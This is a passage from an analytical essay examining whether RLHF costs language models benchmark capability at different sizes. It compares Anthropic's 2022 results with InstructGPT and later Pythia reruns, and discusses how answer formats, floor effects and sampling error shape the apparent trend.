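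Still, comparing models at equal distances would be clearly better and fairly easy. Researchers could save each policy at several points during RLHF, run the benchmarks on every copy and plot the scores against KL divergence. If the curves for all sizes matched, the size trend would come from how far each model had moved. If the small models' scores still fell faster, size or one of the other differences would have to explain it. The distance should include any change from context distillation, which Anthropic left out by measuring KL divergence from the distilled model.

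### One family of models

All seven models share a design, a mixture of training text and a set of preference data, which makes them easy to compare with one another. But it also means that a quirk of Anthropic's training could affect the whole trend.

Bai and colleagues also report no repeat runs for the benchmark curves. Two RLHF runs with the same settings can end differently because the policy samples its responses at random, so without repeats nobody can tell how much of a model's tax or bonus is due to chance. This matters more because the reinforcement learning was sometimes unstable, especially in small models. By comparison, Springer and colleagues averaged their OLMo-1B results over three fine-tuning runs.

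Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since the losses were among the smaller models and the gains among the larger ones. Chance is a greater concern for the gains alone, which appeared in only two models. Repeating each run several times would address this concern, and doing the same with a second family of models would show whether the pattern is specific to Anthropic's.

### Evidence that size still mattered

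Bai and colleagues answered the concern about unfamiliar responses by pointing out that crowdworkers judged even models more than fifty times smaller than the largest to have improved with RLHF. They found this "quite interesting" because they had expected the unfamiliar responses to make training difficult. If the preference model's scores had been close to meaningless for the small models' responses, people would not have preferred the RLHF-trained versions.

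This is good evidence that RLHF worked as intended at around 800 million parameters. It is weaker evidence about the smallest model, which is about sixty times smaller, and it covers only how much people liked the conversations. The preference model may have been accurate enough to make the small policies' conversations more likable and still have made enough mistakes to increase their alignment tax.

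The 13-billion-parameter model is stronger evidence that size itself matters. Like the small models, it learned from judgements of a larger model's responses, and its teacher in context distillation was four times its size. It still did better than its base model on the zero-shot tests, so neither condition is enough to cause an alignment tax, although both could do more harm when the difference in size is greater. The same argument doesn't apply to overtraining, because the model was trained on only 31 tokens per parameter.

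## How the tests and their scoring shaped the trend

Anthropic's scoring method could have produced part of the change from a tax on small models to a bonus for large ones. Four of the seven language tests used an answer format that favours large models. This probably inflated the large models' bonus, although they also improved on two tests that did not use the format. The format cannot explain the small models' losses and may have hidden some of them.

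### Lettered answers

On ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, MMLU and OpenBookQA, Anthropic listed the choices with letters before asking for the answer. With an invented question, the layout for the two ARC tests looks like this:

```
Question: Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?
Choices: (A) helium
(B) carbon dioxide
(C) neon
(D) argon
Answer: (B) carbon dioxide
```

The test compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four possible endings after "Answer:". On ARC and MMLU, the ending contains both the letter and the text of the choice. On OpenBookQA, it contains only the letter. HellaSwag has no letters, and each possible continuation directly follows the description, so the four choices never appear together in the prompt.

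Researchers call the method without letters cloze scoring. It is close to what a base model learned to do, estimating how likely text is, but a correct answer can lose because it is long or oddly worded. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) recommended letters partly for this reason in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*. When they scrambled the capitalization of the answers on three tests, the accuracy of OpenAI's programming model Codex fell by an average of 12.4 points with cloze scoring and 1.3 points with letters.

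To answer with a letter, however, a model has to find the right answer and then match it to its symbol, as *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) explains. Robinson and colleagues call this extra matching step symbol binding. A model that can find the right answer but cannot match it to its symbol will score about as well as random guessing.

Bai and colleagues acknowledged that listing the choices tends to raise large models' scores and lower small models' scores, so some results improve suddenly with size. They called the resulting resemblance to a "grok" curve "arguably misleading". Grokking is a sudden improvement that researchers have seen in some small networks after long training.

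### How letters could create a bonus

The base models and the RLHF-trained models answered questions in the same format, so the format can produce an alignment tax or bonus only if RLHF changes how well a model handles answer letters. Results from OpenAI's models suggest that further training can change this ability a great deal.

Robinson and colleagues measured symbol binding by putting the choices of each question in every possible order, which gives 24 versions of a four-choice question. A model that binds well should pick the same answer each time, even if that answer is wrong. In one example, GPT-3 picked A both when A was pizza and when A was French beans. On 100 OpenBookQA questions, the largest instruction-following version of GPT-3 was about twice as consistent as GPT-3 itself. A smaller instruction-following version was hardly more consistent than chance. As in Anthropic's results,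 only the larger model seemed to benefit.

The next table shows how many percentage points higher the large instruction-following model scored than GPT-3, with five worked examples before each question. In StoryCloze, the model must choose the right ending to a short story, and RACE-m is a reading test from middle-school English exams. For cloze scoring, the table uses each model's best result from three ways of adjusting for how long or common an answer is.

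| Test | Gain with cloze scoring | Gain with letters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 1.0 | 36.0 |
| StoryCloze | 6.0 | 26.8 |
| RACE-m | 9.6 | 39.4 |

On OpenBookQA, the same two models are 1 point apart or 36 points apart, depending only on the scoring method. If Anthropic's RLHF had a similar effect on symbol binding, the bonus on the four tests with lettered answers would have been much smaller under cloze scoring.

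The effect may have been smaller than this. GPT-3 was still far behind with five worked examples, whereas Anthropic's large base models caught up with the RLHF-trained ones when given examples. Anthropic's base models may already have been better at symbol binding, perhaps because a tenth of their training text was Python. Robinson and colleagues thought that code teaches binding because programs constantly attach names to values, although a small model they tested after code training still did poorly.

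The 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models also gained from RLHF on zero-shot HellaSwag and Lambada, which don't use lettered answer choices, so such choices cannot be the only cause of the average gain, though they may have increased it.

### When models learn to use letters

The boundary that Bai and colleagues put at about 10 billion parameters may partly reflect the size at which their models learned to answer multiple-choice questions by letter. In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested 15 base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters using both lettered answers and cloze scoring, which compares the probabilities a model gives to the text of each answer. On ARC-Challenge, the weakest eight scored close to chance with letters but above chance with cloze scoring, so they had some relevant knowledge that the lettered format didn't measure. Cloze scoring instead understated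 the knowledge of the strongest model, Llama3-70B, which scored 69.0% with it and 93.7% with letters.

Size did not fully determine which format suited a model. StableLM2, with 1.6 billion parameters, did better with lettered answer choices on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and OpenBookQA, while the larger Falcon-7B did better without them on all three. *Arabic Stable LM* (2024) describes a 1.6-billion-parameter chat model that came second among small models on a lettered Arabic exam. Testing a range of sizes in another model family could therefore put the boundary at a quite different size.

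The amount of training also matters. Gu and colleagues followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model through pretraining and found that its scores on lettered MMLU questions stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, then rose past its cloze scores. Anthropic trained all its models on 400 billion tokens. The OLMo model had different training data, so the matching figures may be a coincidence, but training for some of Anthropic's models could have ended shortly before they would have learned the format.

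The scoring format strongly and consistently affects newer models' accuracy. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 of them without worked examples. Average accuracy with letters was 73.5% on OpenBookQA and 34.4% on HellaSwag, compared with 43.9% and 70.8% with cloze scoring. Anthropic used letters for the exam questions but not for HellaSwag, which gives a capable model the better format on each test. A small model might have done better with cloze scoring on all of them.

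It is hard to tell from a question which format will suit a model. Lee and colleagues chose each question's format by its grammar, using cloze scoring only when an answer completed the sentence smoothly. On OpenBookQA, this lowered accuracy by an average of 17 points compared with using the better format throughout. A classifier trained on the models' own results raised HellaSwag scores by 5.7 points, but its input included the position of the correct answer, so some of that gain may not be real.

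Gu and colleagues recommend testing every model in both formats and keeping the higher score. To measure an alignment tax, researchers could do this separately for the base model and the aligned one. Anthropic's large models might then show a smaller bonus, and its small models a larger tax, because cloze scoring would detect knowledge that the small models could lose.

### All-or-nothing scores

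*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. Critics replied that some of these jumps in ability come from how researchers score the tests.

Multiple-choice accuracy gives full credit when the right answer is the most probable one, and no credit otherwise. For example, the most probable wrong answer to a question might have a probability of 30% in three models of increasing size, while the right answer has probabilities of 20%, 28% and 32%. The models improve steadily, but they score 0, 0 and 1 on the question. If many questions are like this one, accuracy jumps between the second model and the third.

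A survey of the debate, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that smoother measures remove some but not all of the jumps. In some cases, training runs that differ only in their random starting point fall into two distinct groups. Anthropic reported a single run at each size, so a sudden change between 2.7 billion and 13 billion parameters could be partly due to luck.

All-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate a tax or a bonus, but it cannot turn one into the other. If RLHF made the right answer less probable relative to every wrong answer on every question, the number of correct answers could only fall or stay the same. For a real loss to look like a gain, RLHF would also have to improve another skill that affects the score, such as matching answers to their letters.

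### Floor effects

The 25% that guessing earns on a four-choice test is a floor, and it hides losses in models that are already close to it. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, then

score = k + (1 − k) / 4

Suppose RLHF makes a model forget half the answers it knows on a four-choice test, and the model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer. A small model that knew 4% of the answers would drop from 28% to 26.5%, a loss of 1.5 points. A large model that knew 60% would drop from 70% to 47.5%, a loss of 22.5 points. The large model's loss is 15 times as big, even though both models forgot the same proportion of what they knew.

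Floor effects therefore weaken the trend Anthropic found. Small models showed severe losses even though several tests could hardly measure them. Most of the fall in the average must have come from tests on which the small models still scored well above the floor. The following table uses invented scores for a small model to show how this could happen.

| Test | Base model | RLHF-trained model | Change |
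|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| OpenBookQA | 26% | 25% | −1 |
| ARC-Easy | 27% | 25% | −2 |
| TriviaQA | 2% | 1% | −1 |
| HellaSwag | 32% | 28% | −4 |
| Lambada | 45% | 25% | −20 |
| **Average** | **26%** | **22%** | **−4** |

Here Lambada accounts for 20 of the 28 points lost across the seven tests. The model mainly became worse at finishing passages from stories, though the average alone could suggest that it became worse at everything. The losses in Anthropic's small models were probably spread more evenly, since Bai and colleagues wrote that performance fell on "a wide variety of evaluations".

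Guessing earns almost nothing on TriviaQA and HumanEval, so their floor is effectively zero, but small models start close to that floor too. A programming model that solves 3% of HumanEval problems cannot lose more than 3 points to alignment training. Researchers could report the loss as a share of the base model's score, but when the score is so low, one or two problems would change that share a lot.

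### Sampling error

A test contains only a sample of the questions it could have asked, and another sample would give a slightly different score. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. For a score p on n questions, it is

√( p × (1 − p) / n )

About 95% of the time, a measured score falls within two standard errors of the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. The table gives the standard error of a 25% score, and of the difference between two such scores if each came from a separate set of questions.

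| Test | Questions | Standard error of one score | Standard error of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | 40 | 6.8 points | 9.7 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | 3.4 points | 4.8 points |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 1.3 points | 1.8 points |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 0.9 points | 1.3 points |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.4 points | 0.6 points |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |

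These figures assume that Anthropic used every question, with one attempt at each programming problem. More attempts per problem would reduce the error, but not the part that comes from having so few problems.

The last column overstates the uncertainty in an alignment tax, because the base model and the aligned model answer the same questions. If a problem is hard for both, it lowers both scores and has no effect on the difference. Only the problems that one model solves and the other does not affect the comparison. If the base model alone solves b problems and the aligned model alone solves c, the standard error of the difference is

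√( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n

If a base model solves 41 of the 164 HumanEval problems and the RLHF-trained version solves 49, the bonus is 4.9 percentage points. If 37 of the solved problems are common to both, the base model alone solves 4 (b) and the RLHF-trained version alone solves 12 (c). Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 4.9 points, so the bonus could easily be chance. The paired formula gives 2.4 points, so the bonus is about twice its standard error. The evidence is still moderate, since a fair coin would split 16 problems at least this unevenly about 8% of the time.

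Bai and colleagues called their programming gains modest, and a modest gain at one model size on 164 problems is weak evidence by itself. The 52-billion-parameter RLHF-trained model led at every number of attempts they tried, which strengthens the evidence somewhat, but those results aren't independent because they all came from the same problems. The QuixBugs results in the 2021 study are even less certain, because each of the 40 problems changes the score by 2.5 points.

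The average over seven language tests is much more precise. The five multiple-choice tests together add only about 0.4 points to its standard error, and Lambada and TriviaQA have thousands of questions each, so the choice of questions is very unlikely to explain the small models' severe losses on this average.

Prompt layout and other sources of variation usually affect test scores more than extra questions would, so Gu and colleagues use only 1,000 questions from the larger tests. The ARC-Challenge scores they give for one model, Mistral-7B, range from 54.9% to 78.6% across different set-ups, a spread far wider than any sampling error in the table.

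### Narrower output distributions

RLHF tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer outputs, so Bai and colleagues searched over sampling settings on HumanEval. This concentration can also affect tests without random sampling, depending on what is being scored.

If the answer is a single letter, making the model more confident doesn't change its score, because the most probable letter stays the most probable. With longer answers, extra confidence can change which answer is most probable, because the model becomes more confident separately at each token.

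Sharpening a model's probabilities can change which answer it rates as more likely, even if its knowledge stays the same. Suppose a right and a wrong answer are each two tokens long, and the model chooses between two possible tokens at every step. It gives the right answer's tokens probabilities of 40% and 95%, and the wrong answer's tokens 60% each. Multiplied together, these give the right answer 38% and the wrong answer 36%. Squaring each probability and rescaling, which is the same as halving the temperature, changes the right answer's tokens to 31% and 99.7%, and the wrong answer's to 69% each. The wrong answer is now more likely, at 48% against 31%.

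A narrower output distribution could raise or lower a score on tests with longer answers, such as HellaSwag. A simple check would be to score the base model at several temperatures. If it matched the RLHF-trained model at a lower temperature, narrowing would be enough to explain the difference in their scores.

Narrowing also makes some kinds of text very improbable for a trained assistant, which distorts tests that require that text. Anthropic had this problem when it measured gender bias, because RLHF-trained models rarely completed a sentence about a job with a gendered word. It solved this by putting the gendered word first and the job second, after the phrase "For work". The new sentences were ordinary text for both the RLHF-trained models and the models they came from, and the biases of the two groups correlated strongly.

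The first version of the test could have led readers to think that RLHF had largely removed a habit that was still there. TriviaQA scores may be misleading in the same way if RLHF has made bare answers unlikely.

### New ability or easier elicitation

The large models' bonus on the language tests disappeared when the questions came with worked examples, which suggests that RLHF mainly made existing knowledge easier to draw out with a question. A model can gain a zero-shot bonus while losing knowledge. In the invented example below, each model has learned the answers to a share of four-choice questions, can give only some of those answers in the test's format, and guesses on the rest.

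| | Base model | RLHF-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers it knows | 60% | 56% |
| Share of these it can express, zero-shot | 50% | 75% |
| **Zero-shot score** | **47.5%** | **56.5%** |
| Share of these it can express, few-shot | 95% | 95% |
| **Few-shot score** | **67.8%** | **64.9%** |

The RLHF-trained model has less knowledge than the base model, but it scores 9 points higher zero-shot, which hides the loss. The loss shows in the few-shot results, where it scores about 3 points lower. Anthropic's few-shot results make a hidden loss of this kind unlikely in the two largest models, at least on average.

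But few-shot scores are an imperfect measure of knowledge. Lee and colleagues found that even ten worked examples often failed to make up for an unsuitable format. Examples may also help an RLHF-trained model less, because it was trained on conversations, not lists of solved exam questions. In that case, equal few-shot scores could hide a small gain in ability. On Lambada, Anthropic used a fill-in-the-blank layout only in the few-shot version, so the two versions differed in format as well as in the number of examples.

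Researchers could better separate ability from elicitation by briefly training both models on each test's format, using questions that are not in the test. If this erased the RLHF-trained model's lead, the lead would have come from familiarity with the format, whereas any remaining lead would suggest a real gain in ability.

The HumanEval results also point to elicitation, because the HHH prompt brought out more working code than RLHF did.

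### The case for a negative alignment tax

Some people who work on AI alignment see results like Anthropic's as evidence for a "negative alignment tax", meaning that a method of making AI safer also makes it more capable. They argue that commercial competition will keep pushing developers towards more capable systems, whatever safety researchers advise. If a safety method reduces performance, its use depends on developers' restraint or on regulation. If it doesn't affect performance, developers still need a reason to use it. But if it improves performance, even developers who care nothing about safety will use it to avoid falling behind.

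On this view, researchers should look for methods that improve safety and capability together. A developer could still give up a little safety for a little more performance, but both could be better than they were without the method. RLHF is the usual example. It made assistants less toxic, and the leading companies adopted it largely because it also made the assistants more useful. Supporters generally concede that RLHF is an imperfect alignment method and may not work on much more advanced systems, but they need it only to show that such methods can exist.

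The main objection is that comparing RLHF models with base models uses the wrong baseline. RLHF rewards whatever people prefer, which includes useful answers as well as harmless ones. A competitor who cares nothing about safety would use the same method to train for helpfulness alone, rather than sell a base model. Bai and colleagues trained models this way, and crowdworkers who judged only helpfulness preferred them to the models trained for both goals. Adding harmlessness training therefore made the assistant less helpful, at least in the crowdworkers' judgment. Researchers would have to compare the two kinds of assistant on the benchmarks to learn whether it also lowers accuracy.

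If the bonus comes only from making a model's existing abilities easier to elicit, developers also have less incentive to adopt alignment training. They could get the same performance from a good prompt, or from training on ordinary instructions, without the part of the method that makes a model safer. Even a real gain in the usefulness of today's assistants wouldn't show that a safe advanced AI would be as easy to build as a dangerous one.

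Making correct answers easier to elicit still has practical value. Most people ask an assistant questions without including solved examples, so zero-shot performance is closer to what they get. Adding examples to prompts also raises running costs. Someone choosing between a base model and an RLHF-trained one is better off with the model that answers correctly without examples, even if the other could answer correctly with them.

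Elicitation can only bring out knowledge a model already has. Once an assistant answers bare questions as well as its base model does with the best possible prompt, better elicitation cannot raise its score further. Anthropic's models were still far from that point in 2022, so they had room for larger gains from elicitation.

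## Other size comparisons, from InstructGPT to later open models

Size comparisons from outside Anthropic give mixed results on whether the alignment tax shrinks as models grow. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) found that larger open models forgot less during instruction tuning, while *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), which also studied open models, found no consistent effect of size. In two older experiments with RLHF, the largest models often lost the most. Nobody appears to have repeated Anthropic's full sweep on another family of models, so each comparison also differs from the original in its training, its tests or both.

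### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

OpenAI published its InstructGPT paper in March 2022, a month before Anthropic's RLHF study. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters in three stages.

1. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, used about 13,000 prompts.
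2. The contractors ranked sets of four to nine responses to about 33,000 prompts, and a preference model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the rankings.
3. PPO trained the fine-tuned models to write responses that the preference model scored highly, using about 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers.

Policies of every size learned from the same preference model, which makes it easier to see the effect of policy size.

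In early experiments, RLHF made the models worse at some public tests. OpenAI therefore trained a second version of each model, called PPO-ptx, that kept learning from GPT-3's original training text during reinforcement learning. Training maximized the average of

r − β × log(π_RL / π_SFT) + γ × log π_RL(pretraining text)

Here r is the preference model's score, π_RL is the probability the current policy gives to a text, and π_SFT is the probability given by the fine-tuned model it started from. The first two terms are the same reward and KL penalty as in Anthropic's setup. The third rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well. OpenAI set γ to 27.8 for PPO-ptx and to 0 for plain PPO. It used eight samples of pretraining text for every response in reinforcement learning, about 2 million samples in total, which doubled the training time.

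### The tax at each size

An appendix to the InstructGPT paper lists scores for the base models and both trained versions, so the alignment tax is easy to calculate. SQuAD asks questions about a passage, including some that the passage does not answer. DROP also asks about passages, but answering its questions requires steps such as counting or comparing numbers. The translation test is from French to English. The table gives the tax in points, and negative numbers are bonuses.

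| Test | PPO, 1.3B | PPO, 6B | PPO, 175B | PPO-ptx, 1.3B | PPO-ptx, 6B | PPO-ptx, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, zero-shot | 6.6 | 11.2 | 20.6 | 6.5 | 11.4 | 4.5 |
| SQuAD, few-shot | 10.8 | 10.0 | 17.8 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 3.0 | 7.6 | 14.5 | 3.0 | 9.3 | 12.3 |
| DROP, few-shot | 3.8 | 3.0 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 4.2 | 2.7 | 3.8 | −0.3 | −1.7 | −2.6 |
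| HellaSwag, few-shot | 2.0 | 0.6 | 3.2 | −0.9 | −1.7 | −2.9 |
| Translation, zero-shot | 10.8 | 9.8 | 14.8 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Translation, few-shot | 9.7 | 5.5 | 13.4 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 3.2 |

With plain PPO, the 175-billion-parameter model had the largest alignment tax in seven of the eight rows. This is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's result, in which RLHF either improved the largest models' performance or left it unchanged.

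The largest model lost a larger share of its base score than the smallest, so its higher starting score does not fully explain its larger drop in points. With plain PPO, the smallest model lost 13% of its base score on zero-shot SQuAD and the largest lost 32%. On zero-shot DROP, they lost 17% and 52%. After PPO, the 175-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower on zero-shot SQuAD than the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with 43.7 points against 45.4.

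Some of the zero-shot tax may come from a change in how the models phrase their answers. OpenAI scored SQuAD and DROP by F1, which measures how much the words in the response overlap with those in the correct answer. If the correct answer is "25 to 44" and the model writes "It was 25 to 44", the response contains all three correct words plus two extra ones, so its F1 score is 75% even though the answer is right. Worked examples show the model that answers should be short, and with them the largest model's tax on DROP fell by about half. Its tax on SQuAD hardly changed, so wordiness is unlikely to be the only cause.

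A few tests in the same appendix look more like Anthropic's results. On RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if a conclusion follows from a passage, plain PPO lowered the smallest model's zero-shot score by 4.7 points and raised the largest model's by 14.1. But RTE has only 277 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3 points, and the pattern disappeared when the prompt included worked examples. The 6-billion-parameter model then lost 9.7 points, while the other two gained. On a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, the few-shot loss was about 5 points at the two smaller sizes and zero at 175 billion parameters.

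Like GPT-3, GPT-4 could lose exam performance in RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) quotes OpenAI's 2023 finding that RLHF on GPT-4 "does not improve exam performance (without active effort, it actually degrades it)".

### What mixing in pretraining text changed

Mixing in pretraining text removed most of the few-shot performance loss at every size. The PPO-ptx models roughly matched their base models on SQuAD, came within 2 points of them on DROP and beat them on HellaSwag, but still lost 2 to 4 points on translation. The zero-shot results were less consistent, with almost no improvement on DROP.

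Under PPO-ptx, the tax on zero-shot DROP rose steadily with size, from 3.0 points to 12.3. HellaSwag is the only test in the table with a bonus that grew steadily, from 0.3 points at 1.3 billion parameters to 2.6 at 175 billion. This bonus was slightly larger with worked examples, whereas Anthropic's vanished with them, so the two seem to have different causes. The additional pretraining text could itself have improved OpenAI's models, since doing well on HellaSwag depends on predicting ordinary text well. The appendix has no scores for a GPT-3 model given the same text without RLHF, which would be a useful comparison.

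Ouyang and colleagues also tried to prevent the losses in the 1.3-billion-parameter model with a stronger KL penalty. They raised β to 2, 100 times its usual value, and penalized distance from the original GPT-3. The losses on SQuAD and DROP remained, and the preference model's scores fell sharply. The losses probably remained because the penalty applies only to the policy's responses to the reinforcement learning prompts, so it does little for skills those prompts don't require. The result makes it less likely that Anthropic's very weak KL penalty caused its small models' losses.

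But mixing also had a drawback, which mostly affected the smallest model. The next table shows the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative when six example questions and answers preceded each question.

| | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 19.3% | 18.6% | 25.1% |
| Plain PPO | 52.4% | 57.4% | 75.2% |
| PPO-ptx | 28.5% | 46.4% | 68.9% |

The mixing removed almost three quarters of PPO's improvement at 1.3 billion parameters and about an eighth at 175 billion. The small PPO-ptx model kept its other abilities partly by learning less of what OpenAI wanted to teach it, at least on this test. Canale's proposal to compare models at a fixed level of safety would account for this. But the contractors liked the PPO and PPO-ptx models' responses about equally.

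### Why the two laboratories' results are hard to compare

OpenAI and Anthropic both ran PPO against a preference model, but much else in their experiments differed.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's 2022 sweep |
|---|---|---|
| **Model sizes** | 1.3B, 6B and 175B | Seven, from 13M to 52B |
| **Training before RLHF** | Imitating answers written by people | Context distillation |
| **Prompts** | Mostly instructions from customers | Conversations, including attempts to provoke harm |
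| **KL coefficient** | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| **Language tests in common** | HellaSwag | HellaSwag |

OpenAI tested no model between 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. The two Anthropic models that gained capability from RLHF, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, fall in that gap. GPT-3 models of those sizes might have gained too, although the trend would then have to reverse again by 175 billion.

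HellaSwag is the only one of Anthropic's seven language tests that OpenAI also reported. On the zero-shot version, plain PPO lowered the score of OpenAI's largest model by 3.8 points, while Anthropic's two largest models improved, so the choice of tests cannot explain all of the disagreement. The KL coefficient is also unlikely to explain it, because OpenAI's penalty was 20 times stronger and should have kept its models closer to where they started.

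Differences in how carefully OpenAI tuned each size could matter more. It tried learning rates over a tenfold range for the two smaller models but only two rates for the largest, to save compute. Plain PPO runs at the smaller sizes failed completely when the learning rate was too high. A better learning rate might have reduced the tax at 175 billion parameters.

### A partial rerun on Anthropic's own data

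Anthropic released its human comparisons as a dataset called hh-rlhf, so other researchers can repeat part of the experiment. *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023) came closest to rerunning the benchmark comparison. It introduced a software library for RLHF and tested it by training four open models on the helpfulness part of the data. Three were Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, from a family that the research group EleutherAI designed for comparisons across sizes. The fourth was GPT-NeoX, an older model with 20 billion parameters.

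The researchers first fine-tuned each model to imitate the responses that Anthropic's crowdworkers had preferred. They then ran PPO with a 6-billion-parameter preference model that agreed with the crowdworkers on 72% of held-out comparisons. At the two larger sizes, they also ran PPO directly on the base model. Smaller models could not learn to raise the preference model's score without the fine-tuning stage.

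A further set of runs used ILQL, a form of reinforcement learning that trains the model on a fixed set of conversations without needing it to write new ones. The reward was +1 for each response the crowdworkers preferred and −1 for each one they rejected.

The benchmarks were six of the seven in Anthropic's average, leaving out MMLU. These are the average zero-shot scores, calculated from the results on each test:

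| Parameters | Base model | SFT | SFT, then PPO | PPO only | ILQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 23.0% | 22.5% | 22.5% | – | 22.5% |
| 1.4 billion | 32.5% | 28.8% | 28.9% | – | 30.9% |
| 6.9 billion | 40.7% | 33.5% | 33.7% | 41.9% | 39.7% |
| 20 billion | 48.5% | 37.8% | 38.3% | 46.8% | 48.2% |

After SFT and PPO, the alignment tax grew with each increase in model size, from 0.5 points (2% of the base model's score) in the smallest model to 10.2 points (21%) in the largest. With ILQL, the tax stayed below 2 points at every size and was 0.3 points at 20 billion parameters. Yet human judges preferred the PPO and ILQL models to the fine-tuned ones at least 60% of the time at all four sizes. Part of ILQL's effect comes from extra components that steer the model as it generates text, which might be why its test scores changed so little.

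PPO without SFT is the closest match to Anthropic's method, which also skipped SFT. It produced a bonus of 1.2 points in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and a tax of 1.7 points in the 20-billion-parameter model. The larger model's tax came entirely from Lambada, where its score fell from 72.0% to 61.8%, and TriviaQA, where it fell from 25.9% to 22.7%. Its scores on the other four tests rose slightly. TriviaQA was also the only zero-shot test on which Anthropic's large models did not improve. These two results are consistent with Anthropic's claim that RLHF can leave a large model's capabilities largely intact, but they cannot show a trend because the comparison included no small models.

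Havrilla and colleagues concluded that the alignment tax comes mainly from supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Pythia on responses from hh-rlhf, which Anthropic's models had written. Their conclusion therefore agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that training a model on text it didn't generate causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning does.

InstructGPT's scores do not fit this conclusion. On few-shot SQuAD, OpenAI's SFT models had a tax of 12.2 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 8.4 at 6 billion and 3.9 at 175 billion. With plain PPO, the largest model's tax was 17.8 points. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI trained its published SFT models for 16 passes through the data, but started PPO from models trained for only two passes with some pretraining text mixed in. Still, OpenAI's SFT tax on this test shrank with size and its PPO tax was largest in the largest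 model, while in the Pythia experiment the SFT tax grew with size and PPO added nothing to it.

The training settings may explain some of the growth in the Pythia experiment. Havrilla and colleagues used the same learning rate for supervised fine-tuning at every size, and it may have been too high for the 20-billion-parameter model. They also noticed that fine-tuning on whole dialogues, instead of only the assistant's responses, made the losses worse. In the PPO stage, they updated eight layers of each model, a much larger share of a small model than of a large one.

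The choice of tests matters here too, because Lambada and TriviaQA account for about two thirds of the points that the 20-billion-parameter model lost after SFT and PPO. Its TriviaQA score fell from 25.9% to 3.7%. One pass through a set of friendly conversations is unlikely to have erased so many facts, especially since the model's scores on science questions fell by only about 3 to 6 points. More likely, the model stopped giving bare answers in the form the test expects.

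### The same data with a different result

EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning to train several Pythia models on hh-rlhf and posted their test scores on Hugging Face. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the family, gives the base models' zero-shot scores. Assuming EleutherAI started from the standard versions of these models, fine-tuning changed Lambada accuracy as follows.

| Parameters | Base model | After SFT | Tax in points |
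|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 18.5% | 13.1% | 5.4 |
| 160 million | 32.8% | 26.0% | 6.8 |
| 1 billion | 56.2% | 56.8% | −0.6 |
| 1.4 billion | 61.6% | 61.5% | 0.1 |

In these models, the alignment tax disappears as size increases, but at a far smaller size than in Anthropic's experiment. A 410-million-parameter model that EleutherAI trained with PPO scored 48.4%, against 51.6% for the base model, according to its Hugging Face page. Its tax of 3.2 points falls between those of the smaller and larger models, although it was trained differently.

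Scores on other tests barely changed. On ARC-Easy, for instance, the fine-tuned models' Hugging Face pages list 43.9% for the 160-million-parameter model, up from 43.5% before fine-tuning, and 57.9% for the 1-billion-parameter model, up from 56.9%. An average over many such tests would have shown little tax at any size.

The two Pythia experiments differ most clearly at 1.4 billion parameters, where both groups fine-tuned a model of the same design on Anthropic's data. In the runs by Havrilla and colleagues, SFT lowered this model's Lambada score by 11.4 points, from 45.8% to 34.4%, while EleutherAI's Hugging Face page shows practically no loss. The two groups probably also used different versions of the test, since their scores for the base model are 16 points apart. Whatever the exact cause, differences in training and testing procedure affected the result at this size more than model size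 did across EleutherAI's four models.

Two other studies trained Pythia models of several sizes on hh-rlhf but measured outcomes other than capability loss. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) examined how RLHF affects trustworthiness in models with 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) used three sizes up to 6.9 billion and reported win rates, or how often GPT-4 preferred the models' responses. Between 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the win rate improved more with PPO than with supervised fine-tuning. Larger models may therefore benefit more from RLHF, but win rates don't measure how much capability they lose.

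### More reward, more tax

The amount of training also affects the tax. Lin and colleagues showed this in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, first released in 2023, with models of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. According to the summary in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, scores on factual tests fell systematically as RLHF raised the reward.

Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the finding is another reason to account for how much training changed each model when comparing sizes. None of the InstructGPT or Pythia comparisons held the reward equal across sizes.

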